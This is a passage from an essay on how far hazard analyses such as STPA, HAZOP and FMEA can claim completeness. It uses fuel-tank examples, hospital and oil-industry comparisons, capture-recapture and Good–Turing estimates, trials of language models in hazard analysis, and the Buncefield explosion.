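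The analysts must also explain how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect. The controller might send the stop signal to a stuck relay, or the pump might stop while the fuel level keeps rising because the fuel is expanding in the heat. Leveson and Thomas include environmental disturbances among the causes to consider here, so a team that left the hot afternoon out of the context table has another chance to find it.

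The STPA Handbook warns against simply listing factors such as "sensor failure", which it says essentially turns the step into an FMEA. Analysts should instead describe how several factors combine to cause the hazard. This is good advice, but it makes the search much larger, with no obvious stopping point. In one example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage on landing because the brake controller receives no touchdown signal. The handbook attributes the missing signal to a wet runway, a delayed wheel-speed signal, a crosswind or failed sensors and switches, and ends the list with "Etc."

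Thomas has been trying to make this step more rigorous. In his slides *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) asked whether the fourth step could be more like the third. He suggested starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for solutions to those, and adding detail only where no solution turns up. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes among its goals for a newer version a way to review the completeness of scenarios and find gaps. Such a procedure should help reviewers find more gaps, but finding none would not prove that the scenarios are complete.

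Starting with broad scenarios is promising because they can cover every possibility. For example, the crew either knows that the float switch is still out of service or does not. If the designer fits a lock that keeps the pump off until the switch is back in service, and the lock works and nobody can bypass it, the pump cannot overfill the tank during that time, whatever the crew knows and whatever distracted it. The analysts then have conservative coverage for this unsafe control action and can stop listing explanations. If they cannot solve a broad scenario, they have to divide it into more detailed ones and again rely on a list that may be incomplete.

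### A pipeline operator missing from the diagram

Suppose the tank's fuel arrives through a pipeline, and a remote operator at another company can raise the flow. The analysts do not know about this operator, so they leave them off the diagram.

After the float switch cuts the pump, fuel keeps arriving at the full rate for three seconds. At the usual 200 litres a minute, this adds 10 litres to the tank. If the remote operator doubles the flow, it adds 20 litres, and the tank overflows because it has room for only 15 litres above the switch. This happens even though the pump and the switch work properly and the remote operator has followed the pipeline company's instructions.

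The third step does not produce the entry "pipeline operator raises the flow while the tank is nearly full", because the analysts apply the four types only to commands on the diagram. Their context tables have no column for the flow. They also miss that the remote operator receives no information about the tank's level, which they might have noticed immediately if the operator had been on the diagram.

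They could still find the problem in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas mention conflicting commands from other controllers as one reason a process may not respond properly. An analyst who asks why too much fuel might arrive after the stop command could also trace the pipe back to its source. But a HAZOP team would find the problem more directly through "more flow", because it can name the deviation before it knows who might cause it. An engineer who uses both methods has a better chance of finding the remote operator than one who uses STPA alone.

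Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can begin with an incomplete control structure, since STPA will help them find missing controls and feedback. This is plausible for gaps next to something already on the diagram, such as the tank operator's lack of information about the float switch. STPA also compensates for some mistakes. If analysts label a command as feedback, they will still examine it, but in the fourth step instead of the third. However, the recommended checks of the diagram mostly compare its parts with one another. One is to confirm that every physical process has a controller. The tank's pump already has one, so this check would not reveal that the remote operator is missing.

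Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which this could have mattered. A car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device disabled cars during ferry crossings, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas use the case to show that an accident can happen without a component failure. It also shows a limit of control structures, because to find this hazard the company's analysts would have had to think of including a ferry in the diagram for an anti-theft device.

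### How much completeness STPA can claim

Leveson and Thomas make some strong claims for their approach. They write that "no causes are omitted from the STAMP model", and that including software and people ensures that the analysis covers all potential causal factors. The first claim may be true of the model, in the sense that it has a category for every kind of cause. That would not mean that analysts had found every cause in each category. A form with a space for "name" can accommodate everyone in a city, but it is not a list of the residents. (Whether analysts find more with STPA than with other methods is a matter for comparative trials.)

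A careful team can support a more limited claim at each step:

| Step | What the team can show | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Every unsafe control action traces to a listed hazard | No loss or hazard is missing |
| Control structure | Each controller on the diagram has the commands and feedback it needs | Every relevant controller and command is on the diagram |
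| Unsafe control actions | The team considered all four types for each command, and every combination of the chosen variables | The variables and their values are sufficient, and each judgement is right |
| Loss scenarios | Each unsafe control action has at least one explanation | No important explanation is missing |

The entries in the middle column are useful because a reviewer can check them, which is more than most hazard lists offer. But the assumptions in the right-hand column are claims of completeness, and a safety argument that relies on the team's list of scenarios holds only if all of them are true.

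### Stating a constraint and enforcing it

A defender of STPA can reply that analysts deal with unlisted causes from the beginning, because the constraints do not depend on any list of causes. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to define hazards "regardless of the cause". The constraint "fuel must not rise above the brim" applies whether an overflow comes from a stuck sensor, the remote pipeline operator, or something nobody has imagined.

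The constraint prohibits an overflow from any cause. The top event of a fault tree, "the tank overflows", also covers every cause, but writing down either one does not prevent an overflow. The constraint has a practical advantage because designers receive it as a requirement, often before they have chosen the equipment, and can then look for a design that limits the fuel level directly. Until somebody shows that the design does so, the constraint only states what the tank must do.

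Analysts can show that the tank obeys the constraint in two ways. The first is to go through the loss scenarios and show that each has a remedy. Leveson and Thomas describe the rest of the analysis as a search for scenarios that could violate the constraints, so this is the natural way to use its results. It works only if the list of scenarios is complete, so it again relies on the closed-world assumption.

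In the second, an engineer shows that part of the design enforces the constraint in every scenario. For example, a valve on the fill line could close when the fuel reached a certain height. If it closed quickly enough at the highest pressure the pipeline could produce, it would stop fuel from the pump whatever the remote operator did. It would not stop fuel from the hose, which has its own connection, or keep the fuel from expanding in the heat. The engineer could therefore claim only that the valve enforces "the fill line must not overfill the tank", which is narrower than the original constraint.

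A system requirement for the Mars Polar Lander barred the use of touchdown data above 40 metres. This constraint applied whether a false signal came from a moving leg, a broken sensor or anything else. According to JPL, it was meant to protect the lander from failed sensors and possible transients (brief false signals like those from the legs). It would have done so if the software had implemented it. But the software specification omitted it, and the engineers who planned the tests worked from the stated software requirements, so nobody tested it.

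JPL also points out that the requirement did not mention the failures it was meant to prevent. The software designers included no protection against transients and did not think they had to test for them. A constraint that names no causes can therefore be harder to implement, because the people who receive it may not see why it matters. Engineers could avoid this by writing the constraint to apply whatever the cause and listing the known causes as examples.

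The review board thought that testing whether the software ignored early touchdown data could have caught the error. Testers could have done this without knowing about the legs, by sending the software false touchdown signals of various lengths above 40 metres and checking that the engines kept running after the lander passed that height. In June 1998, engineers did unfold the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring error kept the sensors from working properly. The software did not register a landing even when technicians pushed up on the footpads.

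## How much hazard analyses miss

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards of a real refinery or hospital, so researchers can't directly count how many an analysis missed. Instead, they can give the same system to two teams and compare the lists, or check whether an analysis includes past accidents. Estimates of the share missed range from a few per cent of major accident scenarios to more than half of all causes. Most come from small studies or from people promoting a method. But in every entry-by-entry comparison of two lists below, each list contained something the other lacked.

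### Two hospital teams

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber examined the work of two teams they had recruited at hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009, each team carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams included people from several professions, and both divided the process into the same five main steps.

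Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Together the teams found 83 distinct failures, and each missed 33 that the other had found. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have spent money on different problems. A manager who had commissioned only one analysis would have received a table that looked complete, with no sign that a second team could add 33 more failures.

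Some of the disagreement may be superficial. One team might write "wrong dose" where the other lists a miscalculation and a misread label separately, and the two hospitals may have worked a little differently. Even so, the comparison provides the kind of measurement missing from the Bayes calculation for completeness. Both teams used a recognised method and had the relevant expertise, yet both lists were incomplete. If that is typical, knowing that a competent team wrote a hazard list barely raises the odds that the list is complete.

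### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of failures.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of failures on both, and N the unknown total. If the second team was equally likely to find any failure, whether or not the first team had found it, then the share of the first list that it found should be close to the share of all failures that it found:

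m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

For the hospital teams, this gives

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147.

The teams found 83 distinct failures, so about 64 of the estimated 147, or 44%, would be missing from both lists. Chance alone makes the estimated total imprecise. A standard version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 144 failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 101 to 186.

The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose the process has 147 failures that each team finds with a probability of 34%, and another 1,000 that neither team could think of. On average, each team would still list 50 failures, with 17 in common, and the estimate would still be 147, because the other 1,000 failures don't affect any number in the formula.

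A less extreme difference also makes the estimate too low. Let pᵢ be the probability that a team finds failure i, and suppose it is the same for both teams and they work separately. The expected length of each list is then the sum of the pᵢ, and the expected overlap is the sum of their squares. With long enough lists, the estimate approaches

(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ² ≤ N.

The two sides are equal only if every failure is equally easy to find. If some failures are harder for both teams to find, the formula underestimates the total.

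Other errors push the estimate up. If the researchers didn't recognise the same failure when it was worded differently, they counted too few matches. Teams with different expertise may also overlap less than chance would predict, because each finds what the other tends to miss. The figure of 147 is useful as a warning that both teams probably missed a lot, but it is too uncertain to treat as a count.

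A large overlap can be misleading too. Suppose two teams each list 20 causes of overflow for the fuel tank, and 18 of them match. Together they have found 22 distinct causes, and the formula estimates a total of 22.2, so the lists look almost complete. But if both teams worked from a description that never mentions temperature, the hot afternoon is on neither list. The teams may agree because they were thorough or because they read the same drawings, and the formula gives the same total either way.

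An engineer who wants a more useful estimate could have the designers write one list and delivery drivers and maintenance staff write the other. The estimate might then be too high, which is safer than being too low, and the two groups would probably find more hazards between them.

### Omitted doses

Shebl and colleagues also compared the hospital teams' lists with the trust's incident reports. They retrieved 52 incidents involving the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009, of which 22 met their criteria. The teams had listed the types of failure in 13 of these. Of the nine they had missed, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route.

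The teams' lists did not cover 41% of the incidents. A random sample of 22 incidents would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 61%, but this sample was not random, because staff choose what to report. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which reporting systems detected only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records, and another in which spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. The 41% figure is too high if staff report omitted doses more readily than other mistakes, and too low if the teams and the staff overlook the same mistakes.

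The percentage also counts incidents rather than types of failure, and the nine unlisted incidents were of only two types, so two extra rows would have covered them all. No incident that the researchers could compare with the lists caused more than minor harm, so the study gives little information about how often teams miss a fatal failure.

Omitted doses are a clear example of a shared blind spot. Both teams missed them, so they appeared on neither list and the estimate of 147 made no allowance for them. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to "the nurse gives the dose" would have found them immediately, as would an analyst who considered the STPA type "not given". They were therefore the simpler kind of missing entry, which the teams had the words to describe.

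The researchers also showed the results to 56 healthcare professionals who had not taken part. Only three replied, all of them consultants, but one noticed that the teams had left out important failures such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources besides their own experience, such as audits and incident reports. This advice takes little effort to follow, and it would have worked here, because nearly all of the omitted doses were probably in the trust's database before the teams met.

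### HAZOPs against a rival method

The Canadian engineer R. J. MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, compared three HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities with analyses of the same facilities using Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before a PFFM meeting, the leader follows the flow through the drawings, imagines each component failing or each operator making a mistake, and enters these causes in the worksheet. The team then works through the causes and adds any that are missing. Each HAZOP had a different experienced leader, and the companies that commissioned the HAZOPs were satisfied with the results.

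| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility upgrade | 58 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products | 688 | 1,470 |

Unlike the first two rows, the third includes duplicates. The HAZOP of the heavy oil facility did not cover a power cut, a fire or a loss of the compressed air that operates the valves. Its team found about as many causes as PFFM in the first two sections of the plant, but only 39% as many in the third and 20% in the fourth. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time, which fits Feltoe's experience of HAZOP, though the HAZOP of the gas well showed no such decline.

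For the coking unit, MacGregor also removed the causes that both reviews had found, which left 95 that only the HAZOP had listed and 1,024 that only PFFM had listed. The HAZOP had therefore found 446 of PFFM's 1,470 causes, or 30%. Dividing the lengths of the two lists, 688 by 1,470, gives a much higher figure of 47%, but that ratio doesn't measure how many causes the lists share.

The HAZOPs also found causes that PFFM lacked. In the first two cases, these concerned equipment position, maintenance, and how often workers sent cleaning devices through the pipes. The gas well's HAZOP team noticed that some injection points had no quills, the small tubes that carry a chemical into the middle of the flow. The team also listed forest fires and hail. MacGregor explains that PFFM leaders do not normally enter storms or other external conditions in advance, because these seldom affect a process except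 through events such as power cuts. A leader who followed this practice for the fuel tank could easily leave out the hot afternoon.

MacGregor runs an engineering firm, leads such reviews himself, and has promoted PFFM since at least 2004, so he has an interest in the result. The comparison was also uneven for the first two facilities, where he compared the record of a HAZOP meeting with worksheets prepared from drawings, without a PFFM meeting to decide whether the extra causes mattered. The coking unit had full reviews by both methods. The 1,024 causes found only by PFFM led to 111 recommendations, and the 95 found only by the HAZOP led to 27. PFFM therefore produced about 4 times as many recommendations from about 11 times as many causes.

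MacGregor then estimates how many serious hazards HAZOPs leave undiscovered. One leader's reviews contained 6,379 causes in a year. He assumes that a HAZOP would miss 51% of them, that 10% of the missed causes could release a hazardous material, and that 10% of those lack adequate safeguards. This gives 32.5 unidentified serious incidents. Both 10% figures are guesses, and the result would be about 3 if each were 3% and 130 if each were 20%.

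### Do HAZOPs contain the accidents that later happen?

MacGregor also cites a review of 21 major US accidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people. The most common contributing factor was failure to identify credible causes during the hazard analysis. The review is good evidence that such omissions can lead to deaths, but it doesn't show how often hazard analyses miss something. Investigators looked only at plants that had accidents, and a hazard that a team found and controlled is much less likely to lead to one.

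Process Improvement Institute, a firm that says it has led many thousands of HAZOPs, takes a more favourable view of the method. It states on its website that when the conditions for a good study are met, the accidents that later occur can be found in the HAZOP report. These conditions include a competent leader, expert team members, reasonably current drawings and separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance during operation.

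The firm has also run experiments in which two equally expert teams studied the same plant. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the omissions were independent, both teams would miss about one major scenario in 400. That is far better than the hospital teams' result, but omissions are unlikely to be independent when both teams have similar training and use the same drawings.

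The two firms' figures conflict less than they seem to, because MacGregor counted causes and the institute counted major scenarios. Dozens of causes can overfill a tank, and a HAZOP team that misses half of them may still list the overflow. The missed causes matter much less if the team then protects against the overflow itself, but MacGregor's figures are more relevant if it protects only against the causes it listed.

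The institute's claim is hard to test, because anyone can explain a missed accident by pointing to a condition that the study did not meet. The firm also has a commercial interest, and it gives no data that others could check. Its criticism of ordinary practice is more convincing, because the firm has less reason to exaggerate how poorly the industry uses a method it sells. It reports that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen during such operations.

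If a hazard analysis had listed an accident that later happened, the list was complete enough in that respect, but the control did not work, as with the Nimrod's hot duct.

### Does STPA find more?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment in which 21 students used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to derive software safety requirements. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. They had two hours for each analysis.

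| Measure | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" (mean) | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Coverage of requirement types (median) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall by dividing the number of requirements from each method by the total number that the students reported with all three methods, so the figures in the first row add up to one. STPA's 44% is therefore its share of the reported requirements, not the proportion of all the requirements there were to find, which is what recall usually means.

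Suppose a system needs 100 safety requirements and the three methods find only four, three and two of them. Their shares would be 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, very close to the published figures, even though at least 91 requirements were missing. The experiment therefore shows which method produced the longest lists, but not how complete any of them was.

Coverage has a similar limit, because the researchers measured it only against the types of requirement that at least one method had found. They took those types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. They describe 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 as means, but in their data these are the medians and the means are 0.70, 0.63 and 0.40, a difference that matters mainly for fault trees.

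The experiment is still some of the better evidence for STPA. The researchers had not developed any of the three methods. They assigned the students to groups at random and did not tell them the hypotheses. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements. However, each method had only three reports, the students had little experience, and nobody checked how many of the requirements would have prevented an accident.

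Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, reported a more even result. They analysed a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, for a total of 30 distinct hazards.

They report 13 hazards in common, but the correct number depends on which list one counts from. Their table matches 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to correspond to two FMEA hazards each. If each of those pairs counts as one, FMEA has 19 hazards, and capture-recapture gives

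22 × 19 / 11 = 38.

By this estimate, both analyses missed about eight hazards. The true number could be much higher, since neither analysis found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. That explanation seems incomplete, because the system waits for a driver to react to a warning, and the driver could misunderstand the warning or come to rely on the brakes.

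In the researchers' comparison, FMEA found eight hazards that they could not match to any from STPA, and five of those had the highest severity score. One was an attacker impersonating a measuring device, and another was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. This counts against the suggestion they had made from the earlier STPA results, that STPA might help inexperienced analysts identify a complete set of catastrophic hazards. But one author carried out the STPA and another the FMEA, so the differences may come from the analysts as much as from the methods.

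In the nuclear industry, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) made a broader comparison of methods for analyzing digital controls. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it covered FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and a fifth method. EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, discussed the work at a meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Power companies had told EPRI that traditional methods were less effective for digital equipment than the companies would like. Torok suggested starting with a method that works down from an unwanted event, then using the result to decide where an FMEA should go into detail. This might reduce a 1,000-page worksheet to 100 pages, though he offered the second figure only as an illustration. EPRI concluded that no single method was adequate for digital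 controls.

Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, describes a blind test of STPA on the controls of a turbine that drives an emergency cooling pump in a nuclear plant. In a real event, the turbine had run too fast although no component had failed. The STPA identified the hazard of commanding the steam valve to open further when the turbine was already running too fast. One possible cause it listed was that the controller received its "enable" signal at the wrong time.

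This is a fairer test than asking whether STPA could have explained a famous accident, if the analysts knew nothing about the event. But Thomas helped to develop STPA, the test covered only one problem, and he does not report whether the other methods also found it. The analysis also listed many other possible causes of the same command, including failed sensors, corrupted signals and valves in unexpected positions. To prevent the event, an engineer would have had to pick out the right cause and address it.

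Other comparisons also favoured STPA. In one, described by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA and the aviation industry's standard process to an aircraft's wheel brakes and reported that STPA found hazards the standard process had omitted. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system's functions can fail. Together, the trials give moderate support to the claim that STPA finds hazards that older methods miss, especially in software. They do not support using STPA alone, because in the one comparison that matched its hazards against those from FMEA, FMEA found serious hazards that STPA had missed.

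### Analyses by language models

Engineers have begun to use language models for hazard analysis. Models do not tire during a long analysis, and their training data may include accidents that nobody on the team remembers. A fair test would measure whether they find hazards that human analysts overlook, but the larger recent trials mostly measure other things.

In *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on hazard analyses from the car industry. They compiled 3,000 cases and set aside 1,000 for testing. Every case concerned the same malfunction, a car that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. Each case gave the models this malfunction and details such as the weather, road layout and vehicle speeds. The models had to describe the resulting hazard and the people at risk, and then rate the risk. They did not have to identify the malfunction themselves, so the trial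 cannot show how many malfunctions a model would leave off a list.

The models scored close to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at naming the people at risk. They did much worse at describing a chain of events that matched the experts' account and the circumstances, with a best score of 0.200. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details of the situation that were critical to the hazard. Another language model assigned the scores, but its ratings agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

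Errors in rating can have the same effect as omissions. Under the car industry's standard, a hazard in the lowest category, "QM", needs no safety measures beyond ordinary quality management. When the models received three worked examples, they wrongly put 14.9% of the more serious cases in this category. The figure rose to 41.0% when the researchers also asked them to write out their reasoning first. A hazard wrongly rated QM stays on the list, but the rating gives engineers no reason to design special protection against it.

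*HARNESS* (2025) tested a system that writes hazard reports for work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 compared 20 of the reports with the corresponding work plans and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness. The reports covered the major hazards but missed some that were specific to a facility. General reading rarely reveals such hazards, and MacGregor's HAZOP teams relied on operators and maintenance staff to identify many of them. Because GPT-4 checked the reports only against the work plans, it may not have noticed when a report omitted a hazard that was also missing from the plan, so even the completeness score could be too high.

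Software that runs a language model for hazard analysis adds further hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies several, including an unlogged call to the model, a misleading system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An engineer who checks only the tool's hazard list could miss these problems.

A better trial would give models a plant's documents from before an accident and count how often the models listed what later happened. The accidents would have to be absent from the models' training data, since otherwise a model might just repeat the investigation's findings. Agreement between models may not show that a list is complete, because models trained on much of the same text may miss the same hazards. Capture-recapture would then underestimate the total, as it did for the hospital teams.

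### The chance that the next event is new

Charles Brown, who chaired the 2013 meeting with EPRI, recalled that small inconsistencies still appeared for months or years after equipment entered service, despite many months of detailed software testing. A record of such discoveries can help engineers estimate how likely the next one is to be new.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Suppose someone has recorded N events and sorted them into types. Let f₁ be the number of types that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

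probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ f₁ / N.

The reason is that removing an event from the record leaves its type unrepresented only if that type occurred once. If this is true of 12 events out of 1,000, each of those 12 is new relative to the other 999, so the next event should have roughly a 1.2% chance of being a new type.

Suppose the owner of many similar fuel tanks has recorded 1,000 overflows and near-overflows, and 12 causes have each appeared exactly once. If the tanks have 200 such events a year, the owner should expect about 2.4 of them to come from causes not yet in the record. This estimate can help the owner decide how much of the tolerated overflow rate to reserve for unlisted causes, and it doesn't require listing those causes or guessing how many there are.

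The estimate depends on how finely the owner sorts the events into types. If "sensor fault" is one type, few types will occur only once. If the owner also sorts by the make of the sensor, the kind of residue and the weather, almost every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The owner should choose the types before counting, and make them specific enough that each calls for a different control.

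The estimate also places no limit on severity. A new event counts the same whether it spills a cupful of fuel or burns down the depot. Suppose one unseen cause accounts for one event in 100,000 and always leads to a fatal fire. It has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a record of 1,000 events, and it adds 0.001 percentage points to the probability that the next event is new. An estimate of 1.2% could therefore be almost exactly right while the owner is unaware of the cause most likely to kill someone. The owner also can't use the 12 causes seen once to judge how dangerous the unseen ones are, because the worst causes may be much rarer.

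The events must also come from the same system under the same conditions, and from a record that would include any new types that occurred. For example, even a long record of injuries from the Therac-20 would have given no warning of the Therac-25 overdoses, because hardware interlocks kept the earlier machine's software faults from hurting anyone. A record is even less useful for predicting a system that searches for gaps in its controls, because the system's next action may depend on which gaps remain.

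The owner of an ordinary tank can start a new count after every significant change, such as a software update or a different fuel. At first, the new count will include too few events for a useful estimate, and this is also when the owner knows least about how the modified tank behaves.

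## Protection that does not depend on listing causes

The owner of a newly modified fuel tank has no useful record of overflows, but a wall around the tank, called a bund, can contain a spill without that record. Suppose the tank holds 20,000 litres and the bund can hold 22,000. If the tank splits open, the fuel stays in the bund whether the split was caused by rust, a lorry or something nobody has imagined.

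The bund needs room for everything that ends up in it:

B ≥ T + q × t + w.

Here B is the capacity of the bund, T is the fuel in the tank, q is the rate at which more fuel arrives, t is the time until it stops arriving, and w is any water in the bund. If the pump keeps delivering 200 litres a minute after the tank splits, it fills the spare 2,000 litres of capacity in ten minutes, or sooner if rain has collected in the bund. An engineer can limit each of these quantities without naming a cause. But the inequality counts only liquid, so it leaves out any fuel that turns to vapour.

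### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north-west of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres and stood in a bund. At 3.05 the next morning, the level gauge stuck while the petrol kept rising, according to *Buncefield*, the 2011 report on the causes by the regulators (the Competent Authority). Three alarms should have sounded but did not, because all three took their readings from that gauge.

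An independent switch higher in the tank should then have closed the pipeline valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so they left it off and the switch did not work. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded at 6.01.

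Analysts could have listed all of this. The gauge had stuck fourteen times since the end of August, and the switch was in much the same condition as the hypothetical float switch that a maintenance crew forgot to return to service. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. The supervisors did not know about the increase because they did not control that pipeline.

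The bund should have contained the spill whatever its cause. The spilled petrol was about 4% of the tank's capacity, so a bund sized for a full tank could easily hold it as a liquid. But the petrol fell from the top of the tank, and a metal plate and a stiffening ring broke it into droplets. *Buncefield investigation*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes experiments showing that most of the evaporation took place during this fall. The vapour was heavier than air, so the bund held it at first, but by 5.46 it was about two metres deep and flowing out in all directions.

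The cloud spread in the still air to about 360 metres across. If it was two metres deep throughout, its volume was about 200,000 cubic metres, roughly 800 times that of the escaped petrol. The explosion and fire injured 43 people and cost £894 million (Marsh, 2026, *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled*). Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

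The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reported in 2006 that planners had expected pools of burning fuel, contained by bunds. The site's operators and regulators had considered a vapour cloud where road tankers loaded, and judged it less dangerous to the neighbours than a large pool fire. They had not thought a huge cloud from the storage tanks credible. The Board at first accepted the common view that the event had no precedent, but soon learned of other large petrol vapour clouds. This omission was therefore of the simpler kind, since planners could already describe the hazard and could have found examples.

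The force of the explosion was harder to foresee. A standard method predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the nearby car parks, but the damage suggested 700 to 1,000 millibars. The Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007) concluded that no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion. A planner who had listed the vapour cloud as a hazard would still have badly underestimated the explosion.

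The bunds then failed to hold liquid. The fire destroyed the sealant in their joints, and pipes that passed through the walls probably expanded in the heat and broke them. Firefighters used 68 million litres of water, more than eleven times the capacity of Tank 912. Only one bund overflowed, because the others leaked, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. The Competent Authority found that the operators' risk assessments had not considered that a fire could involve more than one tank or breach a bund.

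When someone pressed the fire alarm, it started the depot's firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The pump house was next to the bund and downhill from it, and its loss immediately disabled the site's firefighting system.

### Three conditions

A protection can cover causes that nobody has listed if it meets three conditions:

1. Engineers can list the damaging states that the system might enter, even if they cannot list the causes.
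2. The protection works in each of those states, however the system got there.
3. Nothing that puts the system into one of those states can also disable the protection.

Buncefield's bunds met none of these conditions. The planners' list of damaging states included burning pools of petrol but not a vapour cloud beyond the bunds. The bunds' performance depended on how the petrol escaped, since a leak at the base of the tank would have produced much less vapour than petrol falling from the roof. The fire that made the bunds necessary also opened their joints.

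These conditions replace a list of causes with a list of states, which may also be incomplete, but states are often easier to list. An overflow may have hundreds of possible causes, but as long as the liquid is still, they all act through its mass, its density or the volume of the tank.

Showing that protection is independent of the cause is harder, because it must also be independent of unlisted causes, which nobody can test one at a time. The evidence has to come from examining the protection itself. A bund works without electricity, sensors or a padlock, which rules out many ways of disabling it. One bund at Buncefield, which also had metal strips sealing its joints, did not leak significantly in the fire, and its performance did not depend on what had started the fire.

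### Removing the fuel

The most thorough protection is to have nothing dangerous to spill. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, made this argument in *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978), four years after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. His approach became known as inherent safety. Engineers who follow it try to keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so people have fewer chances to make mistakes.

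If the fuel tank's owner replaces petrol with diesel, the fire at the vent becomes very unlikely, because diesel gives off too little vapour at ordinary temperatures to form a flammable cloud. This protection comes from the liquid itself, so a power cut or a careless technician cannot disable it. But a fine spray of diesel can still burn, and a driver might deliver petrol by mistake.

Reducing the quantity also has a drawback. A tank half the size can spill only half as much, but it needs twice as many deliveries, and each delivery is another chance to overfill it.

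A substitute can also bring a hazard that nobody yet knows about. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced. Chemists only recognised the danger to the ozone layer in the 1970s. The substitution protected people from poisonous leaks, whatever caused them, but no list of the old hazards would have revealed the new one.

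### Accidents chosen to bound the rest

Nuclear engineers cannot remove the fuel from a working reactor. They have traditionally designed its protections to cope with a small set of severe accidents, called design-basis accidents. In many water-cooled reactors, one of these is the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. If the emergency cooling can replace water as fast as it escapes from that break, it should also cope with any smaller break.

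In symbols, let h(x) measure how severe accident x is. If the design handles accident x*, and

h(x) ≤ h(x*) for every x,

then it handles every accident, including those nobody has listed. This works if h captures everything that makes an accident difficult to handle. The largest break is the worst for the rate at which water escapes, but it may not be the worst in other respects.

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a reactor slowly lost its cooling water. The leak was far smaller than one from the largest pipe break, which might have been easier to recognise. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators believed that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

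When engineers began to model whole reactors, they found another accident that a pipe break inside the building does not bound. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) mentions it as an example of a significant sequence that earlier methods had missed. In this accident, valves between the high-pressure cooling circuit and a connected low-pressure system fail, and the weaker pipes then burst. If they burst outside the containment (the strong building around the reactor), radioactive material can bypass it and escape.

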